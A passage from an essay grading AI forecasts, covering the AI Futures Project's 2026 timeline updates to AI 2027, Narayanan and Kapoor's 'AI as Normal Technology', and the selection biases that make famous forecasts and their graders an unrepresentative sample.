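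The pace then picked up. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The group defines an automated coder as AI that a company would rather keep using to write software than keep all its human software engineers. By August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), events were moving about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. METR's later findings on the speed-up at Anthropic are also consistent with the mechanism, but other explanations fit them too.

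The group has changed the mechanism as well as the dates. In August it added a step to its model because a company has to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software. This change makes the very fastest takeoffs less likely. The revised model is a new forecast, which its predictions for 2027 will test.

*AI 2027 Tracker*, run by someone unconnected with the group, also checks the scenario. Each prediction has its own page with evidence for and against it and a statement of what would change its status. AI agents gather the evidence, and a person approves each change. The tracker is a useful check on forecasters who grade themselves, but it covers whether predictions came true, not whether they came true for the reasons in the story.

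AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland, discusses three topics separately: growth in the length of tasks AI can do, growth in effective computing power, and the step from superhuman programmers to superintelligence. Forecasts on these topics should also be scored separately. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 covers the first two, but there is little on the third, on which the scenario's most dramatic claims depend.

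The 2021 essay is good evidence that Kokotajlo understood how AI would develop over about three years. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred so far, though the gap has shrunk since the first grading. Its central feedback loop has some support but no clear confirmation. A steady pace of progress through 2027 would be evidence against its timing.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow effects

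*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) appeared in the same month as *AI 2027* and reached almost the opposite conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor, both Princeton computer scientists, think that AI's effects may be as large as those of electricity or the internet but will take decades. They present "AI is normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction, and advice about how to treat it. Only the prediction can be scored as a forecast, and this is difficult because it has no dated threshold.

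The mechanism in *AI as Normal Technology* is clear, though. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that recent progress had mostly been invention, with a little innovation, and that diffusion was still far off. In slides with the same title, Narayanan adds that there is a big gap between models and products, and that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful.

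On this account, AI should change the wider world slowly, even if it progresses quickly in the laboratory. That fits 2026 reasonably well, since models improved quickly while the effects on jobs and profits stayed small. But simple use of AI spread faster than "far off" suggests, and faster than businesses had predicted.

The account's accuracy therefore depends on what diffusion means. Narayanan and Kapoor were too cautious if it means that people use the tools. But few employees strongly agree that AI has transformed how their organisation works, so the account has held up if diffusion means that organisations rebuild their work around the tools. This second meaning is closer to their comparison with electricity, which factories had to be redesigned to exploit. Narayanan and Kapoor should state which meaning they intend in any future version.

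In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists, according to Prospect magazine. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, has since adopted more than 250 AI models, most of them in radiology, and has hired 55% more radiologists. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. The Mayo Clinic's experience shows that heavy use of AI need not reduce jobs, even after nine years. It is weaker as a test of the 2025 essay, because anyone could have known about it beforehand and the early models did much narrower tasks than current ones.

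A quiet 2026, with no wave of layoffs, was also likely on most other views. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a year was 95% on the slow account and 80% on a fast account that expects a wave by 2030. The quiet year would then favour the slow account by a ratio of only about 1.2. Five more quiet years would be much stronger evidence, because they would be unlikely on the fast account.

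Some of the most important evidence may come from inside AI companies. In *AI 2027*, they are the first organisations to rebuild their work around AI. They have the skills, face few outside rules and gain a great deal from moving quickly. AI could spread quickly there and slowly in hospitals and law firms, in which case both accounts would have been right about 2026. They would still disagree about whether faster research leads to systems so capable that the usual obstacles to adoption stop mattering. METR's findings help show whether AI speeds up research, but adoption figures from ordinary businesses provide almost no evidence about that.

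Narayanan and Kapoor reply to some of this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which compares their view with *AI 2027* and explains why they find it hard to see a middle ground. They also argue that people committed to one worldview have trouble understanding the other. They are expanding the essay into a book due in 2027, which would be a good place to add dates to their predictions.

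*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique written a year after the essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people, including the critic, would like it to be true. That may explain why people read it, but it doesn't affect whether the account is correct. Likewise, people may enjoy dramatic stories about superintelligence, but that doesn't affect whether those stories are correct.

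Narayanan and Kapoor have so far forecast economic effects well and the spread of everyday use less well. Their account deserves more credit than a simple guess that nothing will change, because they allowed for fast invention and named the stage where the delay would occur. How much more is uncertain, because they gave no probabilities and the period so far is short compared with the decades they have in mind.

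### Why famous forecasts are a biased sample

These records are well known for different reasons, and each reason distorts the sample differently. Cotra's report became famous before anyone could tell whether it was accurate, because a large foundation commissioned it and people used it. The Olympiad bet attracted attention because of who made it. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is famous largely because it came true. If it had been badly wrong, few people would have graded it, and *AI 2027* might have had a much smaller audience.

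An invented example shows the effect of remembering only successes. Suppose 200 people each make five yes-or-no predictions about AI. Ten of them understand the subject and get each prediction right 80% of the time, and the other 190 are guessing. The number of perfect records we should expect is

from those who understand: 10 × 0.8⁵ = 3.3

from those who are guessing: 190 × 0.5⁵ = 5.9

About nine people will have a perfect record, and nearly two-thirds of them will have been lucky. Someone who hears about only one of the nine, and not about the 191 others, will probably overestimate how strong the evidence from a perfect record is. This doubt applies less to Kokotajlo's essay than to five yes-or-no calls, because the essay contains dozens of detailed predictions that a guesser would have had much less than an even chance of getting right.

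In 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered a bet that AI would not reach certain milestones soon. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of them later wrote that they would very probably lose. He thought that his expected dates for AI had been too late, and that he had failed to notice that they would lose if past trends simply continued. He could have found this failure of reasoning before AI reached any of the milestones. Less famous records like this one help correct the impression that famous ones give, but they are lost unless the forecaster chooses to write about them.

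*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, by contrast predicted very fast progress. *How did Leo do?*, a grading of it from early 2026, found that its clearest miss was revenue. Aschenbrenner had predicted AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the best figure at the time of grading was $60 billion a year. A commenter thought the same gap was not so bad, since it was less than a factor of two. Without a probability range from Aschenbrenner, there is no agreed way to decide which judgment is right.

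The graders are not a random sample either. Alexander, who reviewed Cotra and praised Kokotajlo, worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. Many of the other reviews appeared on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers tend to take fast progress seriously. These graders know the material best, and several have been hard on their friends and on themselves. But there are far more detailed gradings of Kokotajlo than of Narayanan and Kapoor, partly because his predictions were easier to grade and partly because his community enjoys grading them.

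A survey that collects everyone's forecasts before the outcomes avoids most of these problems, because it keeps the inaccurate forecasts as well as the accurate ones. The 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed did this, but about half of its questions concerned benchmarks connected with automating AI research, because it was meant to help track a view of the future like the one in *AI 2027*. This gave people who expect AI to matter mainly through slow changes in ordinary businesses fewer chances to show what they knew.
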